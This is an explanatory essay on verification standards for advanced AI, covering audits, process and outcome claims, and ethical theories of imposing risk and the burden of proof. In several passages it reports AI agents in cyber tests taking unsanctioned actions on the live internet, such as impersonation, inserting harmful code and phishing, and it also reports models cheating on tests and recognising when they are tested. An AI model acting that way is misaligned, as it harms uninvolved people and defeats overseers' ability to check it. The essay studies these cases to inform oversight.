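# Verification standards for advanced AI systems: what an ethical threshold might require

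## What it means to verify a trained AI system

Verifying an AI system means checking a claim about it against evidence that someone other than the claimant could inspect. The claim may concern how a company built the system ("we kept customers' conversations out of the training data") or what the finished system is like ("it cannot talk an amateur through making a virus"). A verification standard sets in advance which claim a developer must show to be true, to whom, with what evidence and how much confidence, and what happens if the developer cannot.

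People rely on verification standards whenever they board a plane or plug in a kettle, but AI has few of them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than they examine consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Yet almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI when Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026. A few governments have begun to write parts of a standard into law. How much verification a developer owes to the people its system might harm is still an open question, as is whether that amount should depend on the model's abilities, the computing power behind it or the number of people it reaches.

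### From data to a working model

A large model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. The developer writes a training program that uses data to adjust the weights until the outputs improve, so nobody chooses them by hand.

In the first stage, pre-training, the program runs the model through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. With text, the model usually has to predict the next fragment of a word. After each wrong prediction, the program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" that has learned a great deal about the world but has no settled way of behaving.

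Post-training shapes the model's behaviour. Developers give it worked examples of good answers and adjust its weights to make similar answers more likely. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and they reward the attempts they like. The reward may be based on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, or on an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them.

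Users seldom interact with the bare model. Developers add filters and software that lets the model browse the web, run programs and keep notes. A model that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps is called an agent. Deployment means putting the resulting system to use, either inside the company that built it (internal deployment) or for outside users (release). Developers keep updating the system after deployment, so a claim verified in March may describe a version that is no longer in use by June.

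### Why the code does not reveal the behaviour

A reviewer can find the line of a bank's software that sets the overdraft fee, but no line of code determines whether a language model is honest. People write the training procedure and the code that runs the network, while the model's abilities and habits lie somewhere in its weights. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network computes by studying its internal parts. Researchers can now extract recognisable features from very large models and trace some of the circuits that connect them. But Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow.

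Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the classical approach to safety engineering, used for flight control and nuclear shutdown systems, requires near-complete understanding of the critical parts. They do not think anyone can understand a machine-learned component that well, and would rather surround it with simpler guards than trust it.

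Developers therefore depend heavily on tests, which are better at establishing what a model can do (its abilities) than what it tends to do when it has the chance (its dispositions). A tester can establish an ability by getting the model to exercise it once, though showing that an ability is absent takes more. A single demonstration isn't enough to establish a disposition. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, calls the question of whether a model will misbehave when it has opportunities "a significantly harder scientific problem". Part of the difficulty is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, so good conduct in tests may not carry over.

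### Verification, validation, evaluation and audit

An AI company might tell its assistant never to send money without the user's confirmation. Verification checks whether the assistant obeys this rule, while validation checks whether it is the right rule. If a fraudster talks a pensioner into pressing "confirm", the rule fails even though the assistant obeyed it, and verification would not have exposed that weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby add that verification, unlike validation, can in principle be perfectly accurate. That requires an exact specification, but AI companies write much of theirs in ordinary prose, so two careful readers may disagree about whether a given answer was honest.

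Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, an evaluation might find that a model solved 61 of 100 hacking exercises. This result counts as verification only if someone compares it with a claim, such as that the model cannot break into a well-defended company network, and outsiders can examine the exercises and what the model did in them.

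In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims, normally carrying out both evaluations and verifications. The auditor may also ask how well the company protects its model weights from theft, or how it decides that a model is safe enough to use. Brundage and colleagues want audits to be this broad because a model can do harm even if it is used only inside the company.

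### Process claims and outcome claims

A verifier might check two kinds of claims. Process claims describe the computing power, data and methods a developer used to train a model. Outcome claims describe the resulting model's abilities, dispositions or risks.

A process claim is relevant to the dispute reported in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. An expert at the University of Copenhagen objected that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work. An outsider would want to know whether those exchanges had entered Claude's training data. A statement that they had not would be a process claim, and somebody would have to inspect the data to verify it, because questioning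 Claude could not settle the matter.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, makes another process claim and two outcome claims. The process claim is that the company does not train against chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. If training penalized bad thoughts in that text, a model might learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway. The outcome claims are that the model "appears to be the best-aligned model that we have released to date", where "aligned" means roughly that it behaves as its makers intend, and that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

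The claim about the training process had exceptions. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the model's chains of thought. The same error had affected two earlier models. To its credit, Anthropic found the error itself and disclosed it. The company knew how many episodes were affected, but it wrote that it did not know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning.

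"We trained it to be honest" is a process claim, meaning that the developer rewarded answers that a human or automatic grader judged to be honest. "It is honest" is an outcome claim, which also covers situations no grader saw. The first claim can be true when the second is false, because training rewards whatever the grader accepts. When Anthropic tested its training monitoring on known tricks, the monitoring did not reliably catch a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. A developer could sincerely say it had trained a model to give correct answers even if the training was full of such episodes.

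Better training records do not by themselves show that a model is safe. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer could record and sign cryptographically: the dataset versions, the training scripts and settings, the type of chip, and the logs of the run. The signature ties those records to one exact model file. Without them, an outsider has little evidence of how the model was made. A file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) identifies the file but, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out, does not show how it was produced. If the records are complete and true, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a verifier might be able to confirm that a developer trained a model to follow a particular "constitution", a document describing how it should behave. The same paper leaves the question of how safety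 depends on the choice of training method to future research.

Even professional testers have mistakenly inferred how a model will behave from the training it received. In 2026 AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. According to The Record, one agent posed as people who did not exist, slipped harmful code into a genuine software project and tried to phish its programmers. The testers had not told the agents to refrain from deceiving people. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, the institute explained that with models that had been through alignment training, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary". The episode is good evidence that inferring behaviour from training is unsafe, but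 poor evidence of how often such actions happen in ordinary use, since a configuration error had left the task without an apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards unusual methods.

Evidence about the training process can still help a verifier. AISI found that every model in a set of cyber tests tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. It concluded that the details of training substantially affect this behaviour. If that is right, knowing how a developer trained a model gives a verifier some reason to expect more or less cheating, but the verifier still has to measure it.

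### The five parts of a standard

Larkfield, a hypothetical company, has trained a new version of its AI assistant and wants to release it. The assistant has 200 million users and can use a computer on its own to open files, write and run programs, send messages and buy things. The table sets out the five parts of a verification standard for the release decision, in a loose version and a strict one. All the figures are invented.

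| Part | Lax version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Larkfield trained the assistant to stay within the user's instructions. | Acting unaided, the assistant takes a seriously harmful step that nobody asked for in fewer than one task in ten million. |
| Evidence | Larkfield publishes its own tests and the results. | The verifier receives the weights, the training records and the logs of supervised trials, and writes tests that Larkfield has not seen. |
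| Confidence | The assistant took no harmful step in 5,000 test tasks. | At least 95%, after allowing for the chance that the assistant recognises a test. |
| Verifier | Larkfield's own safety team | An independent verifier, whose income and access do not depend on a favourable result |
| Consequence | Larkfield discloses any failure and releases on schedule. | Nobody uses the unaided mode, inside the company or outside, until Larkfield has shown the claim. Larkfield withdraws it if later evidence undermines the claim. |

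The lax version barely counts as verification, and only because Larkfield publishes enough for others to inspect. Its claim is about process, and Larkfield could prove it without showing users what the assistant will do on their machines. The strict version's claim is about outcomes, but it is less demanding than it looks. If each user gives the assistant one task a day, a rate just under one in ten million still allows nearly 20 seriously harmful steps daily. A verifier cannot determine whether that risk is acceptable.

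Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that a system that has run for some period without failure has about even odds of running for the same period again without failure, if nothing else is known about it. Applied to tasks instead of hours, 5,000 clean tests give about even odds that the next 5,000 tasks will also be clean. Larkfield's users would get through those in a little over two seconds. Supporting the strict version by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take roughly 30 million realistic test tasks without a single harmful step. In practice, Larkfield would have to combine tests with other evidence in a structured argument, which engineers call a safety case.

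The source of the evidence matters as much as the amount. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a developer's reports of its test results as giving very little confidence on their own. It also raises the problem of proving that the tested model is the one users will get, and estimates that a hardware-based solution is one to four years away. A strict verifier might also re-run randomly chosen parts of the training, an idea in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that has been tested only in limited experiments.

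One existing arrangement for the verifier falls between the two columns. After Claude models reached the open internet by mistake during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate. METR received wide access to transcripts, and staff were allowed to share confidential information with it. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed. This is far more independent than Larkfield's safety team checking its own work, but it falls short of the strict column because the verifier's access can lapse if the company declines to renew it.

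The strict column is also limited by what auditors can currently do. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust. They regard the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A standard that required Larkfield to meet the fourth level today would therefore be a ban on release. Some people would welcome a ban, but they should argue for it openly instead of presenting it as a verification standard.

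Most of the burden comes from the last row. Under the strict version, 200 million people wait for an improved assistant, perhaps for months and perhaps unnecessarily. A rule that forbids release until an outside body approves is a form of licensing. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, records the objection that licensing protects established companies from newcomers. Larkfield could afford the strict version. A ten-person rival offering a similar assistant to 2,000 customers probably could not, and it is not at all obvious that the two should face the same standard.

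## Risk imposed without consent

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses a taxi ride to consider why a company owes the public verification that could delay a release for months. The taxi is nearing a canal bridge that has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks his three passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. Success would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers decline, as nearly anyone would.

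Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. He names three differences. The passengers know the probability of disaster, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are much larger, because the model might greatly benefit millions of people or, in the worst case, kill all eight billion. And the driver asks permission, while Altman had asked few if any of the people affected. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen the developer's obligation to hold back.

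Not knowing the probability of harm clearly strengthens the duty to find out, but it does not obviously strengthen the objection to imposing the risk. A driver who cannot see how far a drawbridge has risen should stop and look, but may drive on if the gap is one centimetre. Similarly, the true risk from a given model might be well above or well below 1%.

The scale of the risk does not by itself establish a stricter duty. Suppose releasing a model gave everyone on Earth five extra minutes and a 1% chance of death. This would be the taxi driver's bargain repeated two billion times, and everyone would have the same reason as the passengers to refuse it. But a very capable model might bring a much larger benefit, perhaps a cure for a disease that would otherwise kill some of them, and people do accept some risk for such benefits. Häggström therefore needs a further premise, such as that losing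 everyone at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths. That premise is plausible, since nobody would be left to repair the damage or learn from it.

The lack of consent counts most directly against the developer. But a company cannot ask eight billion people for permission the way a driver can ask three passengers, so it may owe them something else instead. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what people can demand of those who put them at risk, and these accounts lead to different kinds of verification.

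### A right not to be put at risk

Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The chamber turns out to be empty and the neighbour never hears of it. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, argues that the man has violated the neighbour's rights all the same. No amount of fun could justify what he did, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him. Smith does not discuss AI, but an argument for verification can start from his example:

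1. People have a right that others not expose them to a serious risk of harm, whether or not the harm occurs.
2. Deploying a highly capable AI system may expose people to such a risk.
3. A developer that has not checked the system cannot know whether it does.
4. Someone who may be about to violate a right, and could find out by checking, must check first.

It is difficult to say which risks are "serious" enough to violate someone's rights. If every risk counted, driving to work would violate the rights of each pedestrian on the route, and making toast would violate the rights of the people next door, who have perhaps a one-in-billions chance of dying in a fire it causes. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to avoid this result. A defender of the right can set a threshold below which risks violate nobody's rights, or she can say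 that people may infringe each other's rights for good enough reasons but then owe compensation.

Smith shows that a threshold gives odd results. If the threshold is one in 500,000 and the man picks his gun at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, the neighbour's chance of dying is one in 600,000, so the man has respected the neighbour's rights. In another example, a factory owner can dump poison in a pond he shares with one neighbour, at a one-in-a-thousand risk to her, or in a river with a million people downstream, at a one-in-a-million risk to each. A threshold between those two figures would permit dumping in the river but not in the pond, although there is about a 63% chance that the poison in the river harms somebody. If releasing an AI system to hundreds of millions of people imposes a risk on them, it resembles dumping in the river, because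 a small risk to each person can add up to a large chance of harming somebody.

Allowing infringements for good reasons resolves the river case, because a million small infringements outweigh one. But it also lets a craving for toast justify infringing someone's rights, which makes rights look rather weak. The promise of compensation also becomes less reliable as the risk grows, since a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to pay or be paid.

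Some defenders of driving point out that drivers impose similar risks on one another and that most people share the benefits. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, makes this point against John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, but concedes that pedestrians who never drive may have a stronger complaint. Someone who never uses an AI assistant is in that pedestrian's position, because its mistakes may still affect her and she can't impose a comparable risk on the company that made it.

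Smith's solution is to measure risk in a second way, by how much explanation the harm would need. If the neighbour dies in the roulette game, his death needs no special explanation, however many revolvers there were. If he dies because someone next door made toast, people look for faulty wiring, a gas leak or a sleeping cook. Smith thinks people have a right not to be exposed to harm that would be a normal result of someone's action, meaning a result that needs no special explanation. Careful driving plausibly respects this right, because a death usually means something went wrong.

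A verifier would therefore have to show more than that harm is rare. Larkfield could use millions of clean test tasks to show rarity, but harm is also rare when someone fires a revolver picked at random from a large pile in which almost all are empty. The verifier would also want to know why the assistant stays within its instructions, or to find independent safeguards that would all have to fail before anyone got hurt. Whether a harm would need a special explanation is hard to judge for systems that nobody understands well, because people disagree about what needs explaining. Some would call the configuration error in the British institute's cyber tests a special explanation for the agents' attacks, and others would consider such errors routine.

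It also matters whether risk depends on the facts or on what the developer knows. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They reported that this was very unlikely but recommended further work, and the test went ahead. We now know that ignition was impossible, but the people in charge did not know this. Smith takes the relevant probability to be the one the evidence supports. If so, the physicists imposed a risk that more checking would have reduced, even though the atmosphere was never in danger. An honest check with a favorable result then lowers the risk a developer imposes, as well as measuring it. The right prohibits deployment only if the risk is still serious after checking.

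### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualism, a theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, starts from justification instead of rights. It holds that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person objects on her own behalf, so nobody may add up many small complaints to outweigh one large one. In an example from *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), a contractualist would save one woman from a terminal illness rather than spare any number of people a headache.

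Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, cites Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risky practice if a similar benefit is available at a lower risk. If an inexpensive check would have caught a dangerous fault in time for the developer to fix it, skipping the check exposes people to more risk with no more benefit. They can therefore reject a principle that lets the developer deploy the system unchecked. How much checking they can demand depends on how much weight their complaints have, which contractualists disagree about.

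On the ex ante reading, the weight of a person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone acts. On the ex post reading, it depends on what happens to those who turn out to suffer, even if nobody can name them yet. Rüger illustrates the difference with Johann Frick's case of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. The other independently gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

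Rüger scores a life in full health at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The first vaccine, which leaves every child with a paralysed leg, is worth 8 to each child. The second, which gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health, is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Ex ante contractualists choose the second, and can tell every parent that it was the best choice for their child. But about 1,000 of the million children will die, and at least one almost certainly will. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so ex post contractualists choose the first vaccine.

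Rüger describes a case that counts against the ex ante view, which most people will probably favour here. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. A bystander must tell him either to shoot the one box made of ordinary glass, which will kill Zeta, or to shoot the 25 made of toughened glass, which will crack and disfigure the people inside, reducing the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see Zeta, every contractualist will say to save her. If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the weak one, and each hostage's prospects are about 9.62 if the villain shoots that box and 9.52 if he shoots the others. Ex ante contractualists must then let Zeta die, although only the visibility has changed.

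This problem has practical consequences for AI because a developer has some control over how much it knows about who will be harmed. If not knowing who will suffer weakens everyone's complaint, a developer that avoids investigating is held to a lower standard than one that investigates. Frick's view offers a partial remedy. He considers a vaccine that will fail in children with a certain gene, which only a very expensive test could detect. He would give the vaccine without testing the children because there are "justifiable limits on the resources" that anyone must spend on finding out. This implies that a developer must spend something on verification, but a company and its critics would argue about how much.

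Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, distinguishes people who are unlucky in a genuinely random process from people who are doomed by facts already in place. He would not discount a doomed person's complaint just because nobody has identified her. A trained model is closer to the second case, because any harmful disposition is already in its weights on the day of release, though chance still affects who encounters it. Applying Steuwer's view here requires extending it, since in his main example the government knows that somebody is doomed, and a developer may not know even that.

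Larkfield's strict standard shows how much the two readings can differ in practice. It allows nearly 20 seriously harmful steps a day, or roughly 7,300 a year. If each harms a different user, a user's yearly chance of being harmed is about one in 27,000. Ex ante contractualists would let Larkfield release the assistant if its help is worth that much risk to each user. Ex post contractualists would ask how Larkfield could justify the release to the 7,300 people harmed. Neither group can make these calculations until someone has established the rate of harmful steps. On either reading, a non-user harmed by one of those steps gets nothing in return.

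The ex post view seems to forbid too much. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many supposed alternatives to adding up harms are forms of it, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. Endörfer replies that the ex post view can permit risky conduct if victims are compensated. In the example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to debris from an aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury, so about ten are likely to be injured. Paying each victim $500,000 has the same expected value to each person at risk as giving everyone 50 cents in advance. An ex ante contractualist therefore has no reason to prefer compensating the victims, and Endörfer finds it callous to remind Jeb that he has had his 50 cents. An ex post contractualist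 can require the $500,000 payments and permit the flights.

Compensation works for Larkfield if the harmful steps empty bank accounts, but not if they kill people. A contractualist who wants to rely on compensation therefore still needs to know beforehand what kind of harm to expect, so a promise to pay cannot replace verification.

Contractualism is at its weakest with rare catastrophes. In Steuwer's Gas case, a government can avert a disaster either by causing one man to lose a leg or by releasing a gas that has a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians together. The expected number of deaths from the gas is one. But each Californian can complain only of a tiny chance of death, and because they would all die together, the chance that anyone dies is just as small. Considering the complaint of an eventual victim therefore doesn't make it any stronger. Steuwer concludes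 that even ex post contractualists should allow the gas, although they would forbid a lottery that was certain to kill exactly one Californian. Anyone worried about extinction will find that hard to accept. If the chance were one in a hundred, every Californian would have a strong complaint and the problem would disappear, which is another reason to find out which of the two chances a developer is taking.

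### Wronged without being harmed

In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, and slashed the cars' tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) think the family had a grievance even though the car did not hit him.

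Maheshwari and Nyholm draw on republican political theory, in which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her choices at will and with impunity, even if he never does. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. They argue that a company with unchecked power to expose people to danger has the same kind of power over their safety. Self-driving car companies had moved their tests to Arizona to avoid stricter rules elsewhere, and no procedure required anyone to consult the residents. On this view, the company wronged the residents by deciding alone how safe their streets would be, whatever happened afterwards.

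Compensation does not repair this, because a resident who receives it depends on the company as much as before. Maheshwari and Nyholm instead want institutions that check the power to impose risk and give the people exposed a chance to contest it. A developer that tests its own model carefully but tells nobody the details still holds unchecked power over those people. The relational view requires verification by someone who can refuse the company, on terms that outsiders can challenge. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, comes close to this. The public would deliberate on what failure rate to accept, and the developer could not set it. The figure and its justification would go into a record that regulators could audit and affected people could contest.

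Driving is a problem for the relational view too, because every driver is at the mercy of the others. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is a reason against an activity, but that the activity's benefits can outweigh it. The reply is sensible, but somebody then has to weigh the two, and the theory gives little guidance on how. The theory also doesn't fit babies well, as they admit, because the account of freedom behind it concerns relations between adults. The relational view is much better at showing who should be able to check a developer than how safe the system must be, since even a properly consulted town could have approved a dangerous car.

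### What consent could license

Häggström, citing the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, explains why large projects cannot obtain informed consent the way doctors do before an operation. Giving everyone a veto would in effect forbid any project that affects many people, but if some people cannot opt out, the arrangement is not informed consent. A user who ticks "I agree" cannot consent for the strangers to whom her assistant sends messages, just as the taxi's passengers could not have consented for the crew of the ship below.

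Even universal consent would not make every risk permissible. Most committees that review medical research hold that some risks are too high even for informed adult volunteers. One reason is that people misjudge their own interests, and would be worse off if a single bad decision could make it permissible for someone else to gamble with their lives. When participants cannot consent and would not benefit from a study, research guidelines generally allow it only if the risk is minimal or slightly higher. An AI system that could endanger everyone could endanger small children, who cannot consent, so a developer that appealed to medical ethics might face a stricter limit than it wanted.

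A developer might argue instead that any sensible person would have agreed to the risk. Steuwer gives this hypothetical consent no weight if people would agree only because they lack information, just as a guardian would disregard a ward's enthusiasm for a plan with a flaw that only the guardian could see. A developer can therefore make this argument only if it has looked for flaws that would change people's minds.

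Häggström's substitute is democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw neither condition being met. He would want such elections even if catastrophe were ruled out, because advanced AI is likely to disrupt work and transform society.

If two of the three passengers vote to jump the bridge, the third can still object that they have no right to risk her life. Yet most people accept that a parliament may license airlines and power stations over the objections of a minority. Such a licence is easier to defend when the risk is low, the objectors share the benefits, and the next parliament can withdraw it, but extinction could not be reversed. American voters also have no authority to accept a risk on behalf of Kenyans.

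Collective consent, whatever form it takes, has to be informed. Voters who have only the developers' word for how risky a system is do not know what they are consenting to. Verification would let them check the developers' claims, but it is not a substitute for their consent.

### Deployment as an experiment on the public

Giving people a vaccine first and testing its safety afterwards would have seemed grossly irresponsible even in the worst months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) ask why companies are allowed to do roughly that with risky AI. In 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's standard emergency braking to test its own software. Tesla has for years labelled driving features "beta", a software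 term for products that are nearly ready but still need testing by real users. Facebook altered the emotional tone of what 689,003 people saw, and the researchers counted acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent.

Millar and Heppner borrow three rules from medical research. People should know that they are subjects in an experiment that may harm them. Existing safeguards should stay in place during the experiment, just as patients in a drug trial keep receiving the standard treatment. And companies should report harmful incidents, so that outsiders can scrutinise the experiment and it can be stopped if necessary.

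Consent protects bystanders least. Herzberg was not Uber's customer, so a better consent form for passengers would not have helped her. The rule about safeguards might have, since a research chief at an American road-safety institute thought the Volvo system could possibly have prevented her death. Compliance with that rule is also easy to verify, because an inspector can check whether a car's emergency braking is on without understanding the software that drives it.

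Calling deployment an experiment can be too broad an argument, because releasing any new product is an experiment to some degree. The comparison is strongest when a developer does not know what its product can do and learns it from the public. Häggström notes that people tend to keep discovering new abilities in advanced models for months after release. In that case, verification has to continue after deployment, and the developer has to say beforehand which results would make it stop. Millar and Heppner say they are not asking for onerous testing before release, but this fits poorly with their own vaccine comparison, since testing before release protected the public from bad vaccines.

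Drug trials also start small, typically with a few dozen volunteers. A developer could likewise first give its system to a small group of people who understand the risks. That would work for harms that stay with the user, such as bad medical advice, but less well for harms from an assistant that can write to anyone. During the British cyber tests, an AI agent tried to phish programmers who had not volunteered for a trial and were not using the product.

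## Who carries the burden of proof

However carefully Larkfield tests its assistant, some results will be inconclusive. The burden of proof determines which side loses when that happens. A model can be presumed safe until evaluators find that it is dangerous, or presumed unsafe until its developer shows that it is safe. Both presumptions lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear.

### One trial, two decisions

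Suppose people worry that Larkfield's assistant could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The assistant passes most of the written biology tests, so Larkfield pays for a laboratory trial in which 80 beginners attempt a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. Five of the 40 who have the assistant succeed, compared with three of the 40 who have only the internet (these figures are invented). The difference could easily be luck, but the results are also compatible with the assistant making a beginner six times as likely to succeed.

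Even when everyone agrees about the data, the decision can depend on who carries the burden of proof. If evaluators have to find danger, Larkfield releases the assistant, because they have not found any. But Larkfield has not shown that the assistant gives beginners no substantial help, so it may not release the assistant if the rules require that proof.

Anthropic (2026) described a real case of this when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not strongly support the claim that it was high either. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models become available before such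 studies finish. If other risks are like this, many releases will depend on the default. Anthropic responded by applying the safeguards that a dangerous model would have needed, which amounts to using the second default to choose safeguards.

A bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating in Congress in October 2026 used the first default. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department could block a model only by going to a federal court and making the case itself. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A government lawyer who had only Larkfield's trial results would lose. Safety advocates complained that the bill would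 make dangerous models harder to stop. Anthropic promised a revision, but the wording it admitted was imprecise concerned state laws, not the burden of proof.

An earlier version of Anthropic's own policy had instead put the burden of proof on the company. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic expected to need "a strong affirmative case" about the risk that they would pursue misaligned goals. The two positions are compatible, since a company may hold itself to a stricter rule than it would trust a government to enforce. Still, the bill would protect the public much less than the earlier policy would, if Anthropic followed it.

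Other proposals do not specify whether deployment is allowed by default. OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 for evaluation "gates" before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such a gate could allow deployment unless a tester finds a fault, or block it until the developer shows that there is none. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks, including the EU's, require companies to give their reasons for deploying. This requirement is lighter than a burden of proof because the reasons do not have to convince anyone.

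### Why the developer might carry it

The argument for the second default has four premises:

1. A highly capable AI system could cause severe and irreversible harm.
2. The developer holds most of the information about the system and takes the profit from it.
3. Wrongly releasing a dangerous system is worse than wrongly delaying a safe one.
4. When the evidence is inconclusive, a rule should favour the less harmful mistake, and the loss should fall on whoever could best supply the evidence and stands to gain from going ahead.

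It follows that the developer should have to show that its system is safe enough.

The first premise is true only of some systems. Larkfield can withdraw an assistant that runs on its own servers, but it could never recall weights it had published for download. A model that can do little more harm than introduce errors into a spreadsheet also does not need a rule designed for catastrophes. Whether the third premise holds depends on the harm a delay would cause, which can include deaths.

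The second premise needs a qualification, because a government may know more than Larkfield about what a terrorist group still lacks. But Larkfield knows what went into the model, which tests the model failed and which tests nobody ran. Under the first default, a developer benefits from running few tests because evaluators then have little to find, whereas under the second it can't release a product it knows too little about. This seems the best reason to favour the second default, since even someone who thinks most models are harmless should want developers to test them.

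In January 1986, engineers at the company that built the space shuttle's boosters advised against launching Challenger in unusually cold weather. They later testified that managers had left them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when they were used to having to prove that it was safe. They had too little data from cold launches to do so. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had eroded booster seals on earlier flights that returned safely. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that these safe returns guaranteed nothing unless engineers completely understood the erosion.

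Wasil and colleagues proposed that AI developers should have to present "affirmative safety", a proactive case that their activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Their illustrative thresholds were one in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Developers could draw evidence from a model's outputs, its internal workings and its training, and from the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

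Wasil and colleagues cite nuclear power as one precedent, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. AI developers cannot calculate such a figure from well-understood parts, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on models' internal workings had not yet meaningfully strengthened any safety argument. In 2024, their proposal was therefore much clearer about who should demonstrate safety than about how they could do it.

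### Precaution in international law

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm before scientists have settled whether it will occur. It spread through environmental treaties. In 1991 Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN, explained why small islands could not wait for conclusive evidence of climate change: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing "cost-effective measures".

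In its weak form, the precautionary principle permits governments to act under uncertainty. For example, the World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled in an asbestos dispute that a country may base its health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists. An intermediate version requires governments to act. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has held that states sponsoring seabed mining must take appropriate measures once there are plausible indications of risk.

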